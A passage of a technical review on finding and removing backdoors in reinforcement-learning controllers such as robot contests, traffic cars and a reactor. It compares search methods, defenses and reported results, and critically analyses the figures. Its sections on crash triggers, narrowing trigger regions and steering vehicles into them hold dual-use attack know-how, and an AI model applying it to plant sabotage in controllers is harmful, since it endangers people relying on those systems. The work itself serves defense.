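In Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search instead of training an opponent. This planning method is best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a simulated state, and each branch is an action the opponent could take there. The search follows a promising path, adds a new action at the end, simulates what follows, and uses the result to update the values along the path. A high value means the suspect policy does badly.

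An opponent with continuous actions has infinitely many possible moves, so the search has to choose which ones to try. Chen and colleagues adapt a method from *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The method divides the action space into Voronoi cells, one for each action already tried at a node. Each cell contains the points closer to its action than to any other tried action. With probability ω, the search draws a new action uniformly from the whole space. Otherwise it draws one from the cell around the best action so far.

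The program draws random points until one lies closer to the best action than to any other, so it never has to compute the cells' boundaries. Kim and colleagues argue that this scales better to many dimensions than methods that must decide which dimension to cut next. The method needs no gradients, and they designed it for objectives that change abruptly, as harm does at the sharp edge of a trigger region.

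Suppose the upstream unit in the reactor example sets the feed rate to a value between 0 and 1 at each step. The table shows four expansions of a small tree, without discounting. The cost is the negative of the controller's reward.

| Expansion | Position in sequence | Setting tried | Cost of this step | Cost of the steps after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First step | 0.30 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
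| 2 | First step | 0.80 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | First step | 0.70 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | Second step, after 0.80 | 0.60 | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The first two settings are uniform draws. Their cells meet at the midpoint, 0.55, so the better cell runs from 0.55 to 1. The third expansion draws 0.70 from this cell. This setting scores lower than the setting 0.80, whose cell shrinks to the range from 0.75 to 1. Later draws from the best cell will therefore stay closer to 0.80, while uniform draws continue to test the rest of the range.

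The fourth expansion goes one step deeper and finds a costly continuation. The search passes this result back up the tree with the max-backup rule:

Q(s, b) ← cost of this step + γ · largest Q(s′, b′) among the actions tried next

Here b is the opponent's action and s′ is the state it leads to. With γ = 1, the value of starting with 0.80 rises from 12 to 2 + 30 = 32. If a fifth expansion tried 0.10 after 0.80 and found a total cost of only 6 after the first step, the value would stay at 32. Averaging the two continuations would instead reduce it to 20, and the search might abandon a path that contains a working trigger.

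The example is favorable because a setting of 0.80 already does some harm by itself. Kim and colleagues prove that their sampling method eventually approaches the best action under several conditions, one of which is that the value drops by no more than L times the distance from the best action, for some constant L. If a trigger interval is 0.1 wide and the harm is 1,000 inside it and zero outside, the smallest L that works at the center is 1,000/0.05 = 20,000. The condition holds, but it allows all the harm to disappear 0.05 away from the center, so it doesn't guarantee any harm outside the interval that could guide the search.

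Chen and colleagues search sequences of 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants. They report that results change little over a wide range of search depths and ω values.

### The rules for a valid trigger

After the search, Chen and colleagues replay its highest-scoring sequences and apply a different acceptance rule in each environment:

- For ants, the replayed sequence must cost the policy more than the median of 500 random action sequences by at least 4 × 1.4826 × MAD.
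- For humanoids, the robot must fall, which the program recognizes by a sudden drop in the height of its center of mass.
- For the radio network, the attacker's device must break another device's connection after a period of stable signal.

These rules don't require the accepted sequence to resemble the planted trigger or to be harmless to a clean policy, and they set no minimum number of replays. The detection rates therefore measure how often a search finds a sequence that makes a backdoored policy fail, which is easier than reconstructing the planted trigger.

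The radio network is a simulated mobile network in which the policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. The attacker controls one phone and triggers the backdoor with a sequence of false signal measurements. This setting resembles a plant more than the robot contests do, because the trigger arrives as sensor data from outside. Chen and colleagues sort these backdoors into those that respond to their trigger almost always, about half the time, or rarely.

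### The comparison over 500 seeds

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies for each environment and ran each search on 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the average trigger detection success rate.

| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Radio network, high responsiveness | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
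| Radio network, moderate | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Radio network, minimal | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

The two guided searches perform equally well on the most responsive radio backdoors, but tree search does much better on the others. In the moderate case, its rate is 0.906 and the other search's is 0.484, although Chen and colleagues describe the two as comparable in their text. On Humanoid, some of the gap comes from the limit of 1,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues note that PolicyCleanse reached about 80 percent in its original tests with 3,000 episodes.

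A low success rate per seed can mean either that every backdoor is slow to find or that some are never found. If PolicyCleanse had a success rate of 0.121 on every minimally responsive policy, it would need 24 seeds to find 95 percent of the backdoors, while Plan2Cleanse, at 0.735, would need three. But PolicyCleanse's rate has a standard deviation of 0.133, apparently across policies, so it was probably close to zero for some of them, and extra seeds would help little there. Having only ten policies also limits how far the results generalize, because 500 seeds test the same ten backdoors repeatedly.

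Detection also depended on the strength of the phone's normal signal. For phones far from the base station, with a maximum data rate below 0.5 gigabytes per second, Plan2Cleanse succeeded on 72 percent of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40 percent. For phones close by, the methods performed about equally and detection was harder, because the strong signal masked the trigger's effect. A backdoor could be hard to detect for the same reason in a reactor that normally runs far below its temperature limit, so it makes sense to begin some searches from states close to the limit.

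Chen and colleagues ran the full search on clean models in every environment and found no valid triggers. They also added random noise to each reward in the robot contests, using 30 seeds. Detection stayed nearly the same, with no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. But this noise affected only the search's score and not the robots' movements, whereas disturbances in a plant change the state itself.

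In another test, the policy received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the success rate stayed close to 1. This is encouraging for tasks with few intermediate rewards, but the search's usual guidance doesn't easily explain it. If most ten-step sequences end before the game does, those sequences all get the same score, so the scores can't guide the search toward one branch over another. Random search found triggers on only 3 percent of seeds for humanoids, so something other than step-by-step rewards must have helped.

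Tree search also needed fewer simulator steps per trigger in the reported results. Plan2Cleanse averaged 46 steps on Humanoid and 384 on Ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. These averages probably leave out failed seeds or count repeated discoveries, which come quickly once a search has found a working sequence. One PolicyCleanse attempt on a humanoid takes 60 steps, so 765 steps is about 13 attempts. That can't be typical of a first discovery across all seeds, because the method found nothing in 1,000 episodes on 39 percent of them. A defender should therefore plan for the full 1,000 episodes.

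Chen and colleagues also use the recovered triggers to protect the policy while it runs. When the opponent's action falls near a recovered trigger, a short tree search chooses the response instead of the policy. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 percent. They take successful protection as evidence that they found the real trigger. However, a clean policy won only 47.0 percent of its games under the same conditions, so the tree search seems to improve play in general. On Ant, the defense restored the win rate to 31.3 percent, less than the 40.3 percent that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining.

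### Why random search did well on Ant

Random search found a valid trigger on 58.6 percent of the Ant seeds, almost exactly as often as PolicyCleanse. At this budget, training an opponent was no better than choosing its actions at random. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's movements are so constrained that random ones sometimes activate the backdoor.

If all the policies were equally easy, a rate of 58.6 percent after 1,000 episodes would mean that about one random sequence in 1,100 succeeds. The planted triggers are sequences of many joint movements, so a random sequence would almost never match one closely. The backdoored policies must therefore either respond to a much wider set of movements than the attacker planted or fail for other reasons.

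The acceptance rule may contribute. On Ant, the threshold is set from the results of random sequences, and random search then draws more sequences of the same kind. If those results followed a normal distribution, about one in 31,600 sequences would pass by chance, giving a success rate of 3 percent over 1,000 episodes. But if the ant occasionally trips and loses a lot of reward, many more sequences would pass, whether or not the backdoor caused the trip.

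The "normal" baseline, which scored zero everywhere, doesn't settle this, because the backdoored policy plays without any attempt to trigger it and so never faces an opponent that moves erratically. The searches on clean models did include unusual movements and still found nothing, which suggests that the weakness is specific to the backdoored policies. As with PolicyCleanse, though, the weakness could come from imitation training, which Chen and colleagues also used to plant these backdoors. Random search on clean policies trained by imitation would help separate the two explanations.

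The score of 0.946 on Ant therefore shows that tree search is efficient, but not that it can find a rare trigger. Humanoid and the radio network are better tests of its ability to find one, since random search succeeded on 3 percent of their seeds or fewer. On the radio network, however, random search scores between 0.013 and 0.020 whether the backdoor responds almost always or rarely. If random search were activating the backdoor, it should succeed less often on the less responsive policies, so some of its few successes may be ordinary lost connections.

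### Searching over disturbances instead of an opponent's actions

In a reactor, which has no opponent, a search can instead control the disturbances, such as the feed's temperature and concentration. Engineers already test control systems this way. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses tree search to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search chooses the disturbances at each step. The simulator returns their likelihood and whether a failure occurred, and the reward combines the two.

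A run that ends without a failure can still guide the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) penalizes such a run by its miss distance, which measures how far it was from failing. For a reactor with a limit of 140 °C, a run that peaks at 138 °C would score −2 and one that peaks at 131 °C would score −9. PolicyCleanse's final reward would treat both runs as completely unsuccessful.

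The likelihood term rules out absurd feedstock, but it also favors common failures, and an attacker will prefer a rare trigger. A search for the single most likely failure may therefore keep returning an ordinary weakness of the controller instead of the backdoor. For independent, normally distributed disturbances, a deviation of z standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2, so one step at three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5 and ten steps at one standard deviation lower it by 5.

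*Adaptive Stress Testing* also describes a differential version, which compares two systems. For the reactor, it would search for disturbances under which the suspect policy fails but the plant's previous controller does not. This excludes conditions that no controller could handle. The search can still return ordinary flaws in the suspect policy, so the defender would need to examine the results.

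A plant's disturbances also change more slowly than an opponent's joints move. Holding each setting for ten steps, or half an hour, reduces the 80 unknowns in the upstream example to eight and is more realistic for a batch of feedstock. The search would then miss a trigger that depends on faster changes.

### Searching over sensor readings

If a falsified reading stays constant throughout the rollout, the search involves only one choice, so its tree has a single level. The method then becomes plain Voronoi sampling over possible readings, or over starting states if the trigger is physical.

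The division into cells depends on distance, so the sensors' units matter. Suppose the search has tried A, at 131.5 °C and 0.82 mol/L, and B, at 134 °C and 0.90 mol/L. A new candidate lies at 133 °C and 0.82 mol/L. In raw units, it is 1.5 from A and 1.0 from B, so it belongs to B's cell. Dividing by standard deviations of 1.25 °C and 0.04 mol/L puts it 1.2 from A and 2.2 from B, so it belongs to A's cell. In raw units, temperature almost entirely determines the cells, and the search would hardly refine the concentration. Joint commands in the robot contests have similar ranges, so the problem is much smaller there.

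The waiting period in PolicyCleanse works because the networks in BACKDOORL have memory and keep failing after the opponent stops. It doesn't carry over directly to a reactor policy without memory, which returns to normal as soon as its readings leave the trigger region. If the search removed a false reading before the wait began, the tester would mostly see the controller repairing the damage. The search should therefore keep the candidate reading in place during the wait. For a physical trigger, the tester can let the feed return to normal and watch whether the plant recovers or remains in the trigger region.

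Random disturbances make the max-backup rule less reliable. Kim and colleagues use it because in their setting the same action from the same state always has the same result. Suppose one action always reduces the controller's reward by 10, while another reduces it by 30 in one run out of five and by nothing otherwise, for an average of 6. After ten tries, there is an 89 percent chance that the second action has produced a loss of 30 at least once, and the rule will rank it higher from then on. That ranking may be correct, since an unreliable backdoor would produce the same pattern, but the search can't distinguish a backdoor from bad luck without repeated runs.

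*Voronoi Progressive Widening* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2020) extends the sampling method to systems with random transitions and noisy observations. One of its algorithms averages over several simulated outcomes of each action and provably approaches the best choice as the numbers of actions and outcomes grow. It is practical only for very small problems, because with five actions and five outcomes at each level, a tree three levels deep has 25³ = 15,625 paths.

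Lim and colleagues' practical algorithm limits how quickly a node gains new actions. A node with N visits can have about k · N^α actions, where k and α are constants the user chooses. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, a node with 100 visits has about 20 actions, or five visits per action on average. With repeated visits, the user can tell whether a high cost was luck. The algorithm also balances trying the best-looking action against returning to actions with few visits.

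Tree search normally has to return to a saved state and continue from there, which some plant simulators don't allow. *Adaptive Stress Testing* avoids this requirement by controlling only the simulator's random number generator. The search chooses the seeds, and replaying the same seeds from the start brings the simulator back to the same state. However, returning to step 300 takes 300 simulator steps each time.

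Detecting slow damage requires longer rollouts than Chen and colleagues used. Ten steps are enough for a humanoid to fall, but cover only half an hour in the reactor. With 400-step rollouts, 1,000 attempts on each of 20 seeds would take 8 million simulator steps. At one millisecond per step, that is a little over two hours on a single processor, or almost two days if the search runs each attempt 20 times to average out the disturbances.

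## Studies of triggers made from ordinary operating states

Most backdoors in the experiments described so far respond to a patch or to an opponent's strange movements. In a plant, the trigger could instead be a combination of normal-looking readings that can occur together without anyone tampering with a sensor. Researchers have studied such triggers mainly in traffic control and small navigation tasks.

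### Triggers made of speeds and gaps

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang and colleagues simulate 21 cars on a single-lane loop 230 meters long. Human drivers on such a loop create waves of braking and accelerating. One autonomous car with a reinforcement-learning controller removes these waves in about 50 seconds, after which the cars travel at about 3.8 m/s with gaps of about 5 meters. The triggers combine the autonomous car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

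Wang and colleagues planted one backdoor that causes a crash and another that brings back the congestion. The table lists the readings when each backdoor activated in a simulation and the acceleration that followed.

| Backdoor | Own speed | Leader's speed | Gap | Backdoored policy | Clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | +0.78 m/s² | −2.98 m/s² |
| Congestion | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | −2.1 m/s² | +0.18 m/s² |

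These readings lie in regions that Wang and colleagues define by inequalities on the speeds and gaps. The crash region, for example, is centered on speeds of 4.02 and 1.99 m/s and a gap of 2.36 m.

In the crash case, the gap is closing at 1.76 m/s. If the leader keeps its speed, a car accelerating at 0.78 m/s² hits it after one second, while a car braking at 2.98 m/s² matches its speed after closing only about half a meter. The simulated crash also came one second after the trigger, and the attack worked in all 20 randomly initialized traffic systems. The congestion backdoor takes effect more slowly. The car brakes, then accelerates about five seconds later in response to a second trigger region. The waves return about 25 seconds after the first trigger, so a tester who watches for only a few seconds would miss them.

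The backdoor hardly affects normal driving. The average total reward was 469.210 without the crash backdoor and 468.198 with it, a fall of 0.2 percent. The largest fall in any of the experiments was 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance of the trigger states from genuine traffic data, but they don't report how often those states arise by chance. The distance is 8.8 for the center of the crash region and 15.48 for the congestion region, compared with a 99th percentile of 26.98 for genuine data. These values are probably squared, because the average squared distance of a data set from its own mean equals the number of variables, which is three here. If 1 percent of the points had an unsquared distance of at least 26.98, they alone would raise that average above 7. If so, the triggers are about 3.0 and 3.9 from the center of the data, and the 99th percentile is 5.2.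 Both triggers are plausible as outliers, but a state this close to the center can still almost never occur.

The trigger regions appear to have soft edges. On a two-lane loop, the region was centered on speeds of 4.49 and 2.37 m/s and a gap of 2.56 meters, and the attacker's target acceleration was 0.69 m/s². When the readings reached only 3.80 m/s, 1.81 m/s and 2.08 meters, the policy accelerated at 0.09 m/s², while a clean policy braked at 0.98 m/s². The backdoor had moved the action about 64 percent of the way from the clean policy's action to the attacker's target, and the car still crashed. Soft edges like this could help guide a gradient search.

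### Defenses tested on the traffic controllers

Wang and colleagues didn't run Neural Cleanse, because they considered it designed only for image triggers. They found that image defenses aren't straightforward to transfer to sensor values, since most depend on features specific to images.

Two methods for finding poisoned training data failed to detect the backdoor in a set of 80,000 genuine examples and 800 trigger examples. Spectral signatures looks for examples whose internal features stand out along the main direction of variation, but the trigger examples fell within the normal range. Activation clustering divides the network's internal activations into two groups and measures how cleanly they separate, with 1 as the best possible score. The score was 0.74 for genuine data and 0.75 for poisoned data. Genuine driving data already formed two distinct groups, so adding the trigger examples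 barely changed the score. Both methods also need the attacker's training examples, which the buyer of a finished controller doesn't have.

A later defense changes the controller's output without trying to find the trigger. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems*, replace each action with an average over noisy copies of the readings:

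smoothed action = average over ε of π(s + ε)

where ε is normally distributed noise. They found that the noise worked best with a standard deviation of 10 percent for the two speeds and 40 percent for the gap. Using the same percentage for all three worked less well.

Smoothing helps when most noisy copies fall outside the trigger region. Suppose the trigger is centered on speeds of 3.8 and 2.2 m/s and a gap of 1.9 meters, as in their experiment, and extends 0.3 m/s either way for each speed and 0.35 meters either way for the gap. If the noise percentages apply to these readings, only about 17 percent of the copies land inside. With a backdoored acceleration of 0.42 m/s² and normal braking of 3 m/s², the car then brakes at an average of about 2.4 m/s². If the region is three times as wide in each direction, 82 percent of the copies land inside and the car brakes at only 0.2 m/s². At that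 rate, it would need a gap of more than 6 meters to slow to the leader's speed without a collision. Smoothing therefore works poorly against wide regions, but random sampling finds them easily.

In the experiment, smoothing neutralized every trigger example, and the car still cleared congestion. But Wang and colleagues chose the noise using trigger examples they had generated with the attack's own design method. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker designs triggers would have to choose the noise without such examples, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

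### Driving the car into the trigger region

An attacker can't place the cars directly into the state that triggers the crash. The autonomous car normally brakes as the gap shrinks, so its speed may leave the trigger region before the gap enters it. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023) treats this as a reachability problem, which means determining whether some sequence of allowed maneuvers can take a system from one state to another. The paper defines the trigger region by an inequality on the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. In its tests, the attack reached the trigger region from more than 99 percent of 1,000 sampled starting states.

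This suggests that such triggers could occur on a road. A defender could run the same analysis on a recovered trigger to find out whether traffic can produce it and, if so, from which states.

### What a search would return for the crash trigger

Suppose the crash backdoor activates when the car's own speed is between 3.7 and 4.3 m/s, the leader's speed is between 1.7 and 2.3 m/s, and the gap is between 2.0 and 2.7 meters. The controller chooses a new acceleration once per second. If all three readings are within these ranges when it chooses, the car accelerates at 0.66 m/s² for the whole second. Otherwise it drives normally and can brake at 3 m/s². In steady traffic, both cars travel at 3.8 m/s with a 5-meter gap.

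| Search variable | Result | Outcome in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Added perturbation | leader's speed −1.5 m/s, gap −2.3 m | brief acceleration, no crash |
| Box | the three intervals | crash from nearly all physical states in the box |
| Starting state | 4.0 m/s, 2.0 m/s, 2.4 m | crash after about one second |

The smallest added perturbation changes only two readings, because the car's own speed is already in range. A defender might wrongly conclude that this speed doesn't matter. As in the reactor, a fixed shift also fails from other states. For example, if the car is traveling at 3.0 m/s in congestion, its speed reading stays out of range.

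Even starting from steady traffic, falsifying the readings this way does little harm. After one second of acceleration, the car reaches about 4.5 m/s, which takes it out of the box, so it brakes. By then it has closed only 0.3 meters of the real 5-meter gap. A search scored on crashes would reject this perturbation, although it activates the backdoor. Overwriting all three readings with fixed values inside the box would keep the car accelerating and cause a crash after about four seconds.

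A search over boxes would show that all three quantities matter and how far each can vary. If speeds range from 0 to 10 m/s and gaps from 0 to 20 meters, the box occupies about 0.013 percent of the search space. About 24,000 uniform samples would give a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. The box may only approximate the true trigger region, whose edges depend on the relation between speed and gap.

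A starting state gives the most direct evidence, since the simulated car crashes at once. However, the result is a single point, and the tester also has to place the other 19 cars. Some starting states would lead to a crash under any controller. At 4 m/s, with a stationary leader 2 meters ahead, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 2.7 meters to stop. If the leader keeps its speed, a crash is avoidable when

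(own speed − leader's speed)² / (2 × 3) < gap

For the recovered starting state, the left side is 0.67 meters and the gap is 2.4 meters, so a good controller would have avoided the crash. This check replaces the clean policy that such comparisons usually need. For a reactor, one would similarly have to calculate whether full cooling could still keep the temperature below its limit.

### Patterns the environment can produce

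Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, define an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. Their example from the game Breakout is similar to the case of a plant controller. The trigger could be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction.

Ashcraft and Karra tested two other triggers. In a grid world, the trigger is a short line of lava squares that forms a cross or a T with a longer line. The backdoored policy reached its goal in 97 of 100 normal episodes and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with the trigger. In a pursuit game, the trigger is the moment when an agent is one step away from surrounding its target. This state occurs just before every success, so ordinary testing would expose the backdoor. Ashcraft and Karra suggest that in-distribution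 triggers are harder to detect because many defenses look for anomalies, but they didn't test any defenses.

In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) studied in-distribution triggers in three environments. Two are a grid task and a robot task like those Reese and colleagues describe. The third is a memory task in which an agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. When certain wall squares show the trigger colors, the backdoored policy picks the wrong object.

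| Environment | Trigger | Chance of arising by itself | Normal success, clean and backdoored | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with scattered lava | cross of five lava squares | roughly 1 in 10,000 layouts | 100% and 100% | 93% |
| Memory task | colors of 3, 9 or 12 wall squares | 1 in 216, 10 million or 2.2 billion | 100% and 100% | 100% |
| Wheeled robot with lidar | two obstacles at set angles | not reported | 99% and 98% | 98% |

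In the last column, success means the backdoored policy did what the attacker wanted. The chance for the grid is an estimate that assumes ten lava squares placed uniformly on an 11 × 11 grid. The three-square wall trigger is common enough that a tester would expect to see it between four and five times in 1,000 ordinary episodes.

The success rates for the grid and memory tasks cover only policies that Ashcraft and colleagues selected for working well. In a larger set of 741 attempts on the grid, only 99 backdoored policies reached 95 percent success with the trigger, compared with 239 of 240 on the robot. The failures on the grid offer little protection, because an attacker can discard them and deliver a policy that works.

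In the memory task, the backdoored policies often misbehaved when the wall colors were merely similar to the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by adding near-matches, labeled as normal, to the training environments, which confirms that an attacker can narrow a trigger region this way.

The robot is the closest of the three to a machine controller. Its trigger is two obstacles that stay half a unit from the robot at fixed angles. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that a brute-force search is unlikely to find the trigger because there are practically infinitely many arrangements, but a network also responds to similar arrangements. If it tolerates an error of 10 degrees either way in each angle, two interchangeable obstacles placed at random angles at the right distance match the trigger about once in 162 tries. About 490 tries would give a 95 percent chance of at least one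 match. If the distance is also unknown and the policy responds to a tenth of the possible range, the number rises to about 4,900. The simulator would also have to keep the obstacles in formation as the robot moves.

Ashcraft and colleagues point out that the formation keeps certain entries of the lidar reading nearly constant, much as a falsified signal would. A search that overwrites part of the observation could therefore work here, even though the real attack doesn't require tampering with the lidar. They acknowledge that a sequence in which obstacles follow the robot for many steps would be very unusual, but their policies receive only one step at a time, so each observation still counts as in-distribution. It is less clear whether the trigger would count as in-distribution for a policy with memory.

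### Defenses against in-distribution triggers

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tests a defense that removes the parts of an observation that don't fit the main directions of variation in clean data. In Breakout, this removed a white square in the corner of the screen but not a trigger made to look like a missing tile. The defense took several days to run, longer than it took to train the policy. In a reactor controller, it could remove a reading that breaks the usual correlation between two thermometers, but not a trigger region made up of readings that normally occur together.

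The missing tile looks normal, but the game's rules can't produce it, so it isn't in-distribution by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. A search limited to states the environment can reach would miss this trigger, though one that can alter any reading could find it.

The same paper proposes a detector that learns the normal activity of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes. In the grid world with the lava cross, it detected at best 92 percent of the trigger episodes, with false alarms in 3 percent of clean ones. Both the clean and the backdoored policy succeeded in about 95 percent of normal episodes, so their ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor. The detector did better than activation clustering did on the traffic controller, but its result comes from one backdoored policy on a different task.

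The detector also works only while the policy is running and doesn't identify the trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 episodes, a 3 percent false-alarm rate produces about 300 false alarms for each real trigger. An operator would need a way to respond to alarms without much disruption, such as handing control to a simpler controller for a few minutes.

### Controllers with few sensors

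Many backdoor studies of low-dimensional controllers use a fixed value on one or two sensors as the trigger, instead of a region. In *UNIDOOR*, one trigger for CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, sets the cart's position to −4.8. The standard version of the task ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the center, so this value never occurs in normal operation. Ma and colleagues also set the body angle of a hopping robot to 5, well beyond any angle at which it could still hop. A range check would block both triggers, but not a trigger region inside the normal range.

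Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, call a backdoor passive if its trigger belongs to the original state space. They define the trigger as a set of states from which the backdoored policy goes on to violate a safety limit, so searching over starting states is a suitable way to look for it.

Other attacks use movement over time as the trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the trigger is the path of one or more nearby vehicles, specified in a formal language for describing events over time. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to classical controllers, which compute an action using a few adjustable constants instead of a neural network. An attacker's car speeds up and slows down at a frequency that the poisoned controller amplifies.

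The attack on adaptive cruise control caused a crash in every test, while a controller without the backdoor had none. In lane keeping, 62 percent of the car's body entered the opposing lane, compared with zero without the backdoor. The two defenses limit how strongly the controller can amplify any disturbance, one by adding a penalty during tuning and the other by optimizing for the worst case.

A simple linear controller of this type multiplies the error by the same constants everywhere, so a search for a box of harmful readings is the wrong test. The defender can instead test oscillations of different frequencies and sizes, which leaves only two unknowns to search. The same sweep would be an easy first test for a reactor whose feed rate might carry a rhythmic trigger.

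Burbano and colleagues also ran a falsification tool, which searches for driving scenarios that make a vehicle fail. It found one crash in 30 trials, which they present as evidence that the backdoor is well hidden. However, if the tool finds no crashes with a clean controller, even one crash is a good reason to reject a suspect controller. If the tool finds a crash in one of every 30 trials on average, a defender would need 89 trials for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The true rate is uncertain because the estimate is based on a single crash.

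This is the closest any of these studies comes to a trigger search on a low-dimensional controller, and none tests whether a search can recover a region trigger from one. The traffic controller would be a good first case because its triggers use only three quantities and Wang and colleagues report the centers of the regions. For the crash backdoor, each of the 24,000 sampled starting states would need only a few seconds of simulated driving. The congestion backdoor would need at least half a minute per sample because the first waves take about 25 seconds to appear.

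## Re-runs by other groups and tests on hidden models

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the search method and also chose the backdoors, the settings and the rule for accepting a trigger. Later papers partly check these results by running the older methods for comparison, but their authors were promoting rival methods and had little reason to tune the older ones carefully.

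### Repaired policies in image games

For Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse and BIRD to backdoored Atari policies and measured how well the repaired policies played when the trigger, a 3 × 3 square, could appear. *BehaviorGuard* reports a similar comparison that includes SHINE. The two papers' raw scores differ because Chen and colleagues ended each Pong game at the first point and each Breakout game after 550 steps.

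| Game and source | No trigger | Trigger, no defense | Neural Cleanse | BIRD | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, Chen and colleagues | 22.93 | 16.25 | 6.45 | 19.90 | none |
| Pong, Chen and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.033 | −0.037 | 0.960 | none |
| Breakout, *BehaviorGuard* | 445.3 | 33.1 | 23.2 | 404.0 | 570.9 |
| Space Invaders, *BehaviorGuard* | 722.2 | 114.1 | 396.7 | 653.2 | 951.5 |
| Pong, *BehaviorGuard* | 16.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | none | 17.9 |

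On Breakout and Pong, Neural Cleanse left the policy slightly or much worse than no defense. In the Breakout test by Chen and colleagues, the repaired policy scored only 8.22 even without the trigger, so most of the damage came from the repair. These scores can't show whether the search found the square trigger. Good repair scores are ambiguous too, because retraining can weaken a backdoor even when the search returns the wrong trigger.

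BIRD recovered 55 percent of the lost Breakout score in one paper and 90 percent in the other. Vyas and colleagues had also found that it repaired Atari policies well when the attacker planted the backdoor by altering rewards. BIRD therefore repairs image policies in tests outside the original group too, at least against that kind of attack. None of these re-runs repeated its detection test.

Chen and colleagues report identical BIRD scores with and without the trigger, including the standard deviations (19.90 ± 0.04 on Breakout and 0.960 ± 0.016 on Pong). Two separate sets of games are unlikely to agree that closely, so the table may show the same set twice. If the scores are right, BIRD removed the backdoor completely, and its retraining caused the remaining three-point loss on Breakout.

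Other groups report conflicting results with SHINE. Chen and colleagues used its official code, tried other settings and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reach the published performance and left it out of their comparison. They planted their backdoors with a newer attack, SleeperNets, while Guo and Huang, who follow SHINE's setup, use an older one, TrojDRL. This may explain part of the failure. In *BehaviorGuard*, by contrast, policies repaired with SHINE score higher in all three games than the undefended policy does even when no trigger is present.

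Some of the *BehaviorGuard* figures may not be fresh measurements. On Space Invaders without the trigger, the standard deviation is 34.4 percent of the average score in six cases: the undefended policy, plain retraining and four defenses, including SHINE and Neural Cleanse. Six different policies would be unlikely to match to three digits, so some of these figures may be rescaled versions of a common result. The paper also gives no BIRD score for Pong, which BIRD's designers did not test either. However, it gives running times on its authors' hardware for BIRD (1.3 hours) and SHINE (6.8 hours), which suggests that the authors ran both methods in some form.

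*BehaviorGuard* also tests a trigger in which a patch moves through the four corners of the screen in four consecutive steps, after which the harmful actions begin. On the same recovery scale as before, BIRD averaged 0.74 against this trigger and SHINE 0.88, both somewhat below their results on ordinary attacks. Both methods still repaired most of the damage, although neither search was designed to reconstruct a moving patch.

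### Repaired policies in continuous contests

*BehaviorGuard* compares win rates for robots with continuous observations and actions in three of the MuJoCo contests from the earlier experiments. It gives no Neural Cleanse scores for those contests.

| Contest | No trigger | Trigger, no defense | Plain retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
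| Sumo-Humans | 33.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

The plain retraining column shows how much a defender gains without searching for a trigger. In Sumo-Humans, retraining alone recovered 70 percent of the lost wins and BIRD recovered 78 percent, so the search added little. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the difference was much larger, with retraining alone recovering 31 percent and BIRD 83 percent.

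You-Shall-Not-Pass is also the contest where BIRD's original detector scored no better than one that flags every policy. A method can therefore repair a policy well even if a buyer can't use it to find out whether the policy needs repair. Detection matters more for a reactor, because few operators would let a defense retrain a working controller just because it might have a backdoor.

The SHINE figures here warrant the same caution as those for the image games, because the standard deviations in the three contests (2.0, 3.0 and 1.4 percentage points) are exactly the same with and without the trigger.

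### Detecting individual triggered steps

For PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang measured detection instead of repair. Each method scored individual steps of a game, with higher scores meant to indicate that the backdoor was active. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

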